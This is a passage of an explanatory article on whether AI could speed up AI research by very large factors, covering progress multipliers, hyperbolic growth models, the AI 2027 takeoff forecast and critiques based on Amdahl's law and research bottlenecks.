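# Can AI speed up AI research by very large factors? Hyperbolic growth and the evidence for and against it

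## What a research speedup factor measures and what makes growth hyperbolic

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. AI systems now do much of this work. They write most of the code at the companies that build them, and they increasingly run experiments and suggest new ones. Better systems can do more of the research, which in turn produces better systems. Forecasters disagree about how much this feedback loop can speed up progress, with serious estimates ranging from a few times the human pace to thousands of times.

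*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term to mean AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less, which is easier to date. A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms, data and methods, without more or better chips. Software gets the attention because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, whereas an improved chip design has to wait years for factories and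 data centres.

### The progress multiplier

The usual measure of the acceleration is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software progress runs with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical companion to the scenario *AI 2027*, defines it with a thought experiment in which the leading AI company can't use any AI newer than 2024 to speed up its research. If the company would then need N weeks to make the software progress it would otherwise make in one, the multiplier is N. The paper's estimates range from 5 for an AI that outdoes the best human coders to 2,000 for one far better than the best human at every cognitive task.

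In the thought experiment, neither version of the company may add much computing power, so the multiplier excludes growth in hardware. The version without AI help may still experiment on models and use them to generate training data, but it can't use them as researchers. Its human workforce keeps growing at the historical rate. Both versions start from the same state of knowledge, which makes the multiplier relative. If the remaining ideas are so hard that humans alone would progress very slowly, a multiplier of 250 means 250 times that slow pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this. In their median forecast, human researchers without AI help or extra training compute would need 95 years for the last step, from an AI vastly better than any human at AI research to one vastly better at everything.

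### Coding speed, labour uplift and capability growth

People often mistake other numbers, most commonly coding speed, for a progress multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that an AI at their first milestone makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster, but they expect research as a whole to go only about 5 times faster. Researchers also spend time waiting for experiments to finish, arguing about the results and deciding what to try next, and faster coding helps much less with these.

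The AI company Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, converts this into a research speedup by treating a researcher's output as the product of code and everything else, each raised to the power of its share of working time before AI. If coding took half the time and AI helped with nothing else, 8 times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research output per person. Even that may be too high, since AI-written code can be wordier than human code. A survey by METR (2026) separates "speed" from "value" because people also use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that nobody would have bothered with before, so the time saved per task can overstate what the company gains.

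Kwa's 2.8 is a labour uplift, meaning that AI in effect multiplies the supply of research labour by 2.8. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes two kinds of labour uplift. A serial uplift of 4 means that a company would value its AI tools as much as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour without AI. A parallel uplift of 4 means that it would value the tools as much as having four times as many employees without AI. A serial uplift is worth much more than a parallel uplift of the same size, because four people cannot do one person's thinking in a quarter of the time. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a tenfold serial uplift as a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside.

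Labour uplift normally exceeds the progress multiplier, because labour is only one input. Researchers also need experiment compute, the computing power on which they test ideas, and AI help does not by itself supply more of it. Redwood Research's rough formula is

software progress speed = (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45.

With compute fixed, a serial uplift of 4 multiplies software progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.15. The same formula reduces Kwa's figure of 2.8 to 1.77. The exponents are guesses. Redwood Research considers any labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, so a fourfold uplift would multiply software progress by between about 1.5 and 2.6.

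A speedup in software progress raises overall capability growth by a smaller factor. Forecasters often measure capability by effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency gains from better software. Hardware growth therefore adds to capability whether or not AI speeds up research. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to software and one third to larger training runs. Only the software part speeds up, so 2.15 times the software progress gives (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3, or roughly 1.75 times the overall progress.

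The same chain of estimates can start from capability growth, in which case the factors get larger at each step. Cotra reads METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as showing that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that by now most of this speedup comes from AI help. She infers that software progress was 2 to 3 times as fast and, if labour and experiment compute matter equally, that the labour uplift was the square of that, 4 to 9. She then raises the labour estimate to perhaps 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic could therefore truthfully report a factor of 2 or 10 for the same month, depending on whether it measured capability growth or labour uplift.

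### The loop as an equation

Chan and colleagues describe the feedback loop in two parts. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI R&D, and that workforce builds still better systems, which enlarge it again. To see what the loop can do, let A stand for the quality of AI software, for instance the amount of useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. The usual model ties the rate at which A rises to the level it has already reached:

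dA/dt = kA^p

Here k is a constant and p is the growth exponent. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out what follows from different values of p:

- If p is below 1, A grows more slowly than an exponential. With p = ½ it grows as the square of time, and with p = 0 it follows a straight line.
- If p equals 1, growth is exponential. A rises by the same percentage every year.
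- If p is above 1, the percentage itself rises as A rises. A follows a hyperbola, and the formula gives infinity at a finite date.

Counting doublings shows how A can reach infinity in a finite time. Under this equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. If p = 1, every doubling takes equally long, so infinitely many of them take forever. If p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, infinitely many doublings take only twice as long as the first. The total is finite for any p above 1, though it can be very long if p is only slightly above 1.

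Growth can also be super-exponential, with a percentage rate that keeps rising, without reaching infinity at a finite date. Ord's example is a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the quantity eventually exceeds any exponential but always remains finite. A rising growth rate therefore doesn't by itself show that growth is hyperbolic. The equation above can't describe this case, because every power of A above 1 produces hyperbolic growth.

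What sets p? Most recent models borrow from the economics of innovation, where two quantities govern how research effort turns into progress. The first, λ (lambda), measures how output scales with research labour. Twice as many researchers usually make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way, and λ is then below 1. The second, β (beta), measures how fast new ideas get harder to find as the field advances. With L for the amount of research labour and δ for a constant, the model is

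dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

If the workforce stays fixed, a β above zero is enough to keep growth below exponential. But under full automation, the workforce consists of AI. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the same chips can run, so L rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for L makes the right-hand side a constant times A^(1+λ−β), so p = 1 + λ − β.

Growth is therefore hyperbolic if λ exceeds β. Many authors express this condition through the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. For any positive β, r is above 1 exactly when p is above 1, and both mean that the growing workforce outpaces the rising difficulty of ideas.

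Ord uses the letter r for the exponent, called p here, while Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because p − 1 = β(r − 1), so they are equal whenever β is 1. For other values of β they can differ considerably. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, r is 2 and p is 1.4, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is still 2, but p is only 1.1 and each doubling takes 93% as long. The ratio is enough to determine whether progress accelerates, but calculating how sharply requires the separate values of λ and β.

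The equations also show why a large progress multiplier need not mean accelerating progress. At any given A, the growing difficulty of ideas slows human and AI researchers equally, so it cancels out when the two are compared. Under full automation, the multiplier relative to a fixed human workforce therefore grows as A^λ, while the percentage growth rate of A changes as A^(λ−β). If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so that r is only ½, a hundredfold improvement in A makes the multiplier ten times larger but reduces the growth rate to a tenth of what it was.

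### Solomonoff's doubling example

Ray Solomonoff, a machine learning theorist, quantified the loop two decades after Good. Ord gives a simplified version of the model. Human engineers had been doubling computing speed at regular intervals. If AI takes over their work, each doubling of computing speed makes the AI engineers twice as fast, so they finish the next doubling in half the time. If the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and the formula diverges at year 4. A smooth curve through these points gives a research speed of 4/(4 − t) after t years, which is the hyperbola for p = 2. For comparison, the right-hand column below shows a speed that keeps doubling every 2 years.

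| Year | Speed if each doubling takes half as long as the last | Speed if each doubling takes 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 3.4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 3.98 | 256 | 4.0 |

The hyperbola reaches only 4 after three of the four years, but later goes from 16 to 256 in about twelve weeks. At year 2, halfway to the asymptote, both columns show 2, and a year earlier the exponential is slightly ahead. Someone who measured a speed of 2 at year 2 could not tell from that figure whether they were on the hyperbola, the exponential, or a third curve about to level off at 3. So a small factor today neither refutes nor supports the forecasts of enormous ones.

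Large speedups arrive late for every p above 1, not only for p = 2. The growth rate of A, as a multiple of its starting value, equals the total time to the asymptote divided by the time left. Progress is therefore ten times as fast as at the start when a tenth of the time remains, and a hundred times as fast when a hundredth remains. Chan and colleagues work through a gentler case than Ord's, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress reaches ten times its starting pace after about 17 months, and the doubling times add up to about 19 months if the series continues forever.

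Ord's version leaves out the growing difficulty of ideas (in the notation above, λ is 1 and β is 0), and Ord points out that real chip progress has needed ever more labour and capital. Solomonoff was more cautious about the timing in the original version, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He started from computing costs that halved every four years and assumed that the halving time would drop to two years once the artificial research community matched the human one. In his model, the research community grows at a rate equal to yearly spending on AI machines times the computing power that a dollar buys, and computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Together, these imply that the community's growth depends on the square of its size, so growth is again hyperbolic. The community's size diverges after 4.62 years if a year's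 spending would buy, at starting prices, machines equal to the whole human computer science community, and after 21.51 years if it would buy a hundredth of that.

Solomonoff did not believe the predicted infinity would occur. He wrote that such a result usually means the equations break down near that point, and that the assumption most likely to fail was that computation would keep getting cheaper. He still considered growth by a factor of at least 100 very likely within about 11 years of the artificial community matching the human one.

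Modellers today treat the asymptote in much the same way. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Chan and colleagues write that r must eventually drop below 1 as progress nears computational and physical limits, and Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that the multiplier has to plateau somewhere. The dispute is over how far up the curve the formula holds. Near the asymptote, a small difference in when it fails makes a large difference in the speed reached. In Ord's version of the example, research reaches 16 times its starting speed if the formula fails three months before year 4, and about 240 times if it fails six days before.

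## The case that speedups of 25 to 2,000 times are reachable

The most detailed argument for very large speedups is the takeoff forecast that Kokotajlo and Lifland published in April 2025. Both work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. They describe four AI systems, each more capable than the last, estimate how much each would speed up research, and work out how long it would take to get from one to the next. They use this method instead of picking a growth exponent and following the curve.

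### Four milestones and their multipliers

- A **superhuman coder** does the coding part of AI research as well as the company's best coder. On 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, and each copy finishes tasks 30 times as fast as that best coder. Its progress multiplier is 5.
- A **superhuman AI researcher** does the whole job of the best human researcher, including the choice of experiments, with the same factors of 30 for speed and numbers. Its multiplier is 25.
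- A **superintelligent AI researcher** is as fast and as numerous, but its lead over the company's best researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher. The doubling applies to ratios: if the best researcher's work is worth 3 times the median researcher's, the AI's is worth 9 times the best researcher's. Its multiplier is 250.
- A **superintelligence** has the same kind of lead over the best human professional in every cognitive field. Its multiplier is 2,000.

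The factors of 30 are part of the definitions, but the multipliers are estimates. A workforce 30 times as large and 30 times as fast supplies 900 times the labour, and every member is as good as the best human. But Kokotajlo and Lifland give it a multiplier of only 25, because experiments still take time and computing power.

### How a century of work becomes a year

For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland start by supposing that the company has the new AI but can't use it for research, and that its human staff and stock of chips stay the same size. They then estimate how long the staff would need to build the next system. Their median estimates are 4, 19 and 95 years, which add up to 118 years. For the first gap, they also allow a 15% chance of no wait, because the first superhuman coder might already be a full researcher.

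Kokotajlo and Lifland then divide these times by the multiplier. The multiplier rises during each gap as the AI improves, so they interpolate exponentially between its starting and final values.

Take the gap from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher, which is 19 years of human work. At a constant multiplier of 25 it would take about nine months, and at a constant 250 about four weeks. Suppose instead that the multiplier is 25 × 10^x once a fraction x of the work is complete. Adding up the time for each small piece of work gives

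(19/25) × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 ≈ 0.30 years,

or about three and a half months, which matches the median of the authors' simulation. The first half of the work takes 2.7 of those months and the second half less than one.

| Gap | Human-only time | Multiplier, start to end | Simulated calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
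| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The last column adds up to about nine months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the total is about a year, because each gap could take far longer than its median but can't take less than zero time. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the scenario, their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The late dates come from simulations in which software progress nearly stalls and, by assumption, no training compute is added.

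### Where the numbers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland got the multiplier of 5 by multiplying guesses about how much more a company could get out of its experiments if coding were fast and cheap. The largest gain comes from concentrating chips on the best team. Today, giving that team all the chips instead of a fifth of them might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could start the next experiment as soon as the last one finished. They put this gain at 1.5 to 3, and added smaller factors for shrinking experiments, catching bugs before they ruin a run, and testing more variables at once. After deducting for blind spots that identical AI copies would share, they got 5.8 and rounded it down to 5.

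The same method gave a speedup of 417 times for the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland set this aside as too high, which is a reason to be wary of the method's estimate of 5 as well. Multiplying many separate gains seems to inflate the total. In an earlier survey they cite, researchers' estimates of the individual gains implied a total speedup of about 14 times, but the same researchers estimated about 5 when asked for the total directly.

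Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on surveys for the 25, which they estimated in two ways. One starts with every researcher running 30 times as fast on the same chips, so that each has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thinking. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median estimate was that they would work at 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because work at leading companies needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. (Their formula gives 26%.) Thirty times 22% is about 7. They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, a figure from brainstorming, and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best. A deduction for lost diversity, which they call a wild guess, brings the result to 26.

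The other route uses that earlier survey, in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their estimates of overall AI progress ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because software accounts for only about half of progress, then multiplied by 2.5 for quality, which gave 24.

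The two results agree well, but they are not independent. Both use a factor of 2.5, so an error in it would push both results in the same direction. The factor comes from eight of the authors' acquaintances at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median. Their median answer was 6.25, and the authors took the square root because real companies already employ some of the best people.

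The larger multipliers depend even more on this survey. Respondents attributed a factor of 3.25 to research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. A superintelligent AI researcher is by definition two such steps above the best human, so Kokotajlo and Lifland squared 3.25 to get about 10, which raised the multiplier from 25 to 250. The same reasoning would have added another factor of 18 for superintelligence, but they reduced it to 8 because they expected diminishing returns, and arrived at 2,000. The multipliers above 25 are therefore extrapolated from differences among human researchers to AIs well beyond the best of them.

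The human-only times have even less support. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland called them the biggest weakness of the method, because it is hard even to know how to ask people about them. The 19 years come from a rule of thumb that equal steps in ability multiply the total research time by equal factors. Suppose it takes 10 years of research at the 2025 pace to build an AI as good as the median researcher at the company, and 5 more to match the best. That step multiplies the total by 1.5. A step twice as large multiplies it by 1.5 squared, or 2.25, which raises the total from 15 years to nearly 34, so the larger step takes about 19 years. If matching the best researcher had taken 10 more years instead of 5, the same rule would have given 60 years, and the calendar time for this gap would have gone from three and a half months to eleven.

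Errors in the two sets of numbers can cancel, since halving both the human-only time and the multipliers leaves the calendar time unchanged. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks the multipliers are too high but the human-only times are also somewhat too long. On balance he expects a somewhat slower takeoff than Kokotajlo and Lifland do, with a substantial chance of a much slower one. Three professional forecasters whom Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted about the 19-year gap differed from them in the same way. Their combined forecast was 11.5 years of human work and one year of calendar time, which implies an average multiplier of very roughly 12, compared with about 64 from Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians. So the forecast of superintelligence within a year or two could be about right even if no AI reaches a multiplier of 2,000.

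### No research task left over

A common objection to speedups this large is Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a job that don't get faster limit the speed of the whole. If AI can't do a tenth of research, people will still have to do that tenth at human speed. Greenblatt replies that the milestones exclude this case, because a superhuman AI researcher must be able to do the whole job of the best human researcher. An AI that is brilliant at nine research activities and poor at the tenth has not reached the milestone. AI therefore reaches it only once its weakest relevant skill is good enough, and by then humans don't have to do any of the research.

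The rest of this argument depends on the factors of 30. Suppose research consists of ten activities, the AI is only slightly better than people at each, and extra copies don't help with any of them. The AI still does all ten 30 times as fast. Greenblatt concludes that anyone who doubts the multipliers at this stage has to point to a limit other than human labour, chiefly the computing power for experiments.

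This is a fair reading of the definition, with two qualifications. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify the 30-fold speed as an average over tasks, so a few tasks could be much slower. They also count only thinking time, which excludes waiting for experiments and all other delays. An AI that meets the definition would therefore remove the human bottleneck, but a three-month training run would still take three months.

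This argument makes the milestones much harder to reach, because research at an AI company involves managing people and projects, judging whether a result is trustworthy, and dealing with many subjects outside machine learning. Greenblatt accepts this. He expects that a superhuman AI researcher will probably have to beat human experts at nearly everything except vision, and that it will arrive at about the same time as an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. The remaining disagreement is over the human-only times, specifically whether a median of 4 years is enough to get from an excellent coder to an AI that is better than the best people at all of this. A critic who discussed the point with Greenblatt agreed that this was his real objection. He thought 1.5 to 10 years was too short if "AI researcher" covers the full range of skills, and that the multipliers were too high if it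 covers only a narrow set.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 4-year estimate combines several possibilities. They give a 25% chance that the missing skills need only new training tasks, which human engineers would take about 2 years to build. They give a 30% chance that the training also needs more computing power than the coder's did, so that better algorithms have to come first, and another 30% chance that the gap is a scientific problem, such as learning from less data. Either of these last two would take about 5 years. They expect years rather than decades because AI has overcome similar obstacles in about that time. For example, human researchers went from AlphaGo to the far more data-efficient EfficientZero in less than a decade.

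### Numbers, speed and quality

The more general argument for large speedups is that an AI workforce would be far larger than any human one, work faster, and eventually be better at research. It doesn't depend on these milestones.

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce from tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

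Chan and colleagues say they assume that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems. If it needed ten times the computing power for each token, the workforce would be a tenth the size. The token count is also weaker evidence than it appears, because it measures how much the models wrote in up to eight hours, which may be very different from how much an AI must write to match a day of an expert's work. The 10 trillion tokens are OpenAI's entire capacity, much of which serves customers. At the 5% that Kokotajlo and Lifland assume for research, the workforce estimate falls to between 100,000 and 10 million.

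Even the bottom of that reduced range is many times the human workforce, so AI labour would be abundant even if the estimates contain fairly large errors. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach a similar scale from different inputs. They projected that the leading company would have the equivalent of 10 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, in 2027. With 5% of them, it could run 200,000 copies of the AI, which they equate to 50,000 agents that each work 30 times as fast as the best humans. Together, those agents would do the work of 1.5 million top researchers.

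But progress grows much more slowly than the number of workers. Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves expect 30 times as many workers to yield only 3 times the progress. If that relationship continued to hold, a company that went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million would progress about 20 times as fast, not 10,000 times. Extra speed helps more than extra workers. They estimate that working 30 times as fast yields 7 times the progress, even after accounting for the shortage of computing power. Together, the increases in speed and number of workers account for a 21-fold increase in progress.

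The AIs' speed and numbers stay the same from the second milestone on, so only an improvement in quality could raise the multiplier into the hundreds or thousands. The evidence that AI could be so much better than people at research is indirect. Kokotajlo and Lifland observe that ability among human researchers has a long upper tail, with no sign that the best are close to a ceiling. They argue that it would be a coincidence if the limit of what is possible were just above the best person alive. A population a thousand times larger would probably contain someone better, and human brains are only a small fraction of possible minds. From this they infer that skill at choosing experiments could improve at least a thousandfold beyond the best human. They call this kind of reasoning highly speculative, and compare themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea until he can't stand and wonders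 how deep it is miles from shore.

The most extreme multipliers are so high partly because they compare AI with humans working alone, which makes the multiplier infinite for any discovery that humans alone would never make. *AI 2027* depicts a multiplier of 1,000,000 by 2035, and Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest reading it as a kind of average over fields, with a multiplier of perhaps 1,000 in some and infinite in others. On that reading, the figure doesn't mean that familiar kinds of research go a million times faster.

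### How the forecast has changed

Kokotajlo and Lifland have since become less confident of a very fast takeoff. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the original forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced that forecast. The new model calculates the speedup continuously from coding labour, experiment compute and research taste, rather than giving each milestone a fixed multiplier. Its milestones are also less demanding. An "automated coder" has to replace the company's human coders, but it no longer has to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. A superhuman AI researcher only has to match the best human's research taste and be able to replace the coders.

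The largest change was to the starting date. With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 in the old model and December 2031 in the new one. About two of those five years come from a lower estimate of how much AI help speeds up progress before that point, partly because the old model contained a mistake. Lifland told AXRP that it treated an AI that doubles the speed of research as if it would keep software improving twice as fast indefinitely, although ideas get harder to find. The mistake did not affect the takeoff forecast, where the multiplier compares AI and humans at the same stage of knowledge.

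The takeoff slowed for a different reason. In the 2025 forecast, each doubling of the research speedup took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the one before if only research taste kept improving after full automation. The returns to research effort, r, fall from between 1.6 and 2.8 to about 0.8, so better taste alone would no longer make progress accelerate. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the difference to how quickly AI improves at research taste, which it now estimates from how long AI took to go from ordinary to top human performance in other fields.

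The fast scenario remains possible in this model. Doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as sharply as in the old forecast. The model also includes growth in computing power, which the old forecast excluded, and this brings the chance of getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence as quickly as the old median to 38% as well. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models the feedback loop separately and finds about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that median. Lifland told AXRP that his own median is two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more.

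In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model behind these dates as far too sensitive to the setting for whether the length of coding tasks that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Changing that setting can move the predicted date from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project accepted that people disagree widely about the setting, and in mid-2026 it added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on coding speedups and one on company revenue. All three methods gave similar results. It also judged that actual progress since April 2025 had been 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*.

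The same update made two changes to the takeoff model, with opposite effects on takeoff speed. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI gains research taste after seeing early results from a test of that skill. But the model now also includes the time it takes to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from a better method, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

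## The case that bottlenecks keep speedups small

Steve Newman, who heads the Golden Gate Institute for AI, first criticized the multipliers. His *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) praised the takeoff forecast as unusually well researched, but argued that research could speed up a thousandfold only if AI sped up practically every detail of it. Newman was the critic who later told Greenblatt that his own real objection was to how soon AI would reach the milestones.

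### Amdahl's law and its ceilings

Amdahl's law comes from computer engineering, where it gives the speedup of a whole program when only part of it runs faster:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

S is the overall speedup, f is the fraction of the original working time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it 100 times as fast, then f is 0.5, s is 100 and S is 1.98. Making coding a million times as fast would raise S only to just under 2, because the other half of the work would still take as long as before. However large s gets, S can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

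The same limit gives the largest share of the work that could stay at human speed under each of Kokotajlo and Lifland's higher multipliers:

| Overall speedup | Largest share at human speed | Hours in a 2,000-hour working year | Time to make a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4% | 80 | 15 days |
| 250 | 0.4% | 8 | 1.5 days |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 1 | 4.4 hours |

The real limits are lower than these ceilings, which are calculated as if the rest of the work took no time. If the rest goes 30 times as fast, an overall speedup of 25 is possible only if no more than 0.7% of the work stays at human speed, and a speedup above 30 is impossible without better experiments.

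Newman called such forecasts "pricing to perfection". In his experience, the law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast. He also thought the forecast oversimplified research, which includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. Some of these tasks will be harder to automate than others.

By Kwa's estimate, bottlenecks could already be limiting much of the gain from faster coding. The amount of code at Anthropic has risen eightfold. If extra code is a poor substitute for the rest of research, people would spend the time they save on other research work, so coding would have to be at least 23 times as fast to explain that rise. Each researcher's overall uplift would still be only a factor of 2.75.

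### Better choices and faster copies

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of tasks, and Kokotajlo and Lifland objected to this before Newman wrote. They imagine an AI that is very good at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out. Carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time, so the law seems to limit the speedup to 2, but if each experiment is N times as valuable, progress is N times as fast even though researchers carry out experiments no faster.

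Newman replied that this works only if progress is the product of two things, the quality of experiments and the speed of running them. Real research involves many different activities, and a brilliant choice of experiment won't necessarily make up for a missing dataset. He also expected AI to learn to choose good experiments only after it had learned to run them, too late to help with the early bottlenecks. The AI 2027 forecasters thought that the delay would be shorter and that research taste doesn't have to be learned separately for each activity.

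Newman then illustrated his objection with a numerical example. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but hardly helps with the remaining ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times as fast.

Greenblatt's point that a superhuman AI researcher would still do those ten 30 times as fast raises the ceiling from 100 to 3,000.

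The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the AI is competent at all ten activities. Newman was thinking of AIs that do some jobs too badly to be useful. If very fast agents were bad at choosing experiments, people would still have to choose them. If one of the ten activities stayed at human speed, the ceiling would fall from 3,000 to about 770. By definition, an AI that still needs people for one of the activities has not reached the milestone, although one of the forecasters allowed that a superhuman AI researcher could be slightly worse than people at a few activities.

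### What Newman withdrew

In a follow-up essay, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI had reached each milestone. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean a person with that job title, and had assumed that much of the work of building a model was done by other people. If the term instead covers everyone who helps build a model, AI can help with all of the work.

This did not persuade him that the forecast was right. He said that because the milestones were harder than he had thought, he might now expect them to take longer. He still had trouble believing the multipliers, though he admitted that his intuition might be wrong.

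Newman also softened an argument from Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Greenblatt had pointed out that unforeseen difficulties slow people and AI alike, so they affect the human-only times but not the multiplier. Newman accepted that faster AI progress than most people had expected was a reason not to apply the law, but he suspected that this progress had also shown how much further there was to go.

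He remained unsure how quickly AI will improve at messy tasks, where success is hard to check. He was also unsure whether the usual picture of research as coding and experiments omits activities that would slow a laboratory down, especially if its supplies of computing power, real-world data and human experts barely grew.

### Messy tasks and uneven automation

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Newman helped organise, calls a task messy if its goal is vague, it depends on a lot of context, it involves other people or changing systems, or success is hard to measure. Deciding which line of research to pursue for the next year has all of these features, while fixing a bug until the tests pass has almost none. Bug fixing is also much easier to train AI on, because a computer can check the answer.

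This gives sceptics a reason to discount fast progress in coding. If AI is mainly automating tasks that are easy to specify and check, further progress of this kind only means that it will sooner reach the tasks that are hard to specify or check.

Lifland expects automation to be less uneven. A coding project that takes a person months is also messy, since its aims are vague and there may be no way to check it halfway through. An AI that could do such projects would already have overcome much of what makes other research hard to automate. If he is right, messy tasks delay the superhuman coder as well as the superhuman researcher, so the gap between the two stays fairly short, and takeoff is more likely to start late than to be slow.

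Uneven automation still allows a considerable speedup. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 5 times as fast. With 90% automated it would go 10 times as fast, and with 95%, 20 times. METR (2026), reviewing an Anthropic risk report, criticised the company for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. But going from a 10-fold speedup to a 100-fold one means automating nine tenths of the remaining work, which is presumably the hardest part.

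The outcome depends on whether the remaining tasks stay difficult. Toner and colleagues describe a model in which faster research soon removes each bottleneck. If human researchers would need five years to automate the last tasks, a laboratory working at 10 times the human pace would need six months. In their "expanding pie" model, further progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Research may still go very fast, but it always needs people. The expanding pie is the more serious challenge to speedups of hundreds of times, because new work done at human speed keeps replacing the work that AI takes over.

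### Data, evaluations and outside experts

Newman's other doubt is harder to dismiss by pointing to how the milestones are defined. Lifland told him that they cover whatever researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to make AI better at AI research. Lifland was inclined to exclude work done by anyone else, and the main example he could think of was data collection. An AI could therefore qualify as a superhuman AI researcher and still have to wait for people outside the company.

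Another possible bottleneck is the supply of training environments, which are simulated settings where an AI practises a task and software scores the result. Building them is mostly programming, though, and an employee of a leading AI company told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to make about a thousand of them, far more than he could have made alone.

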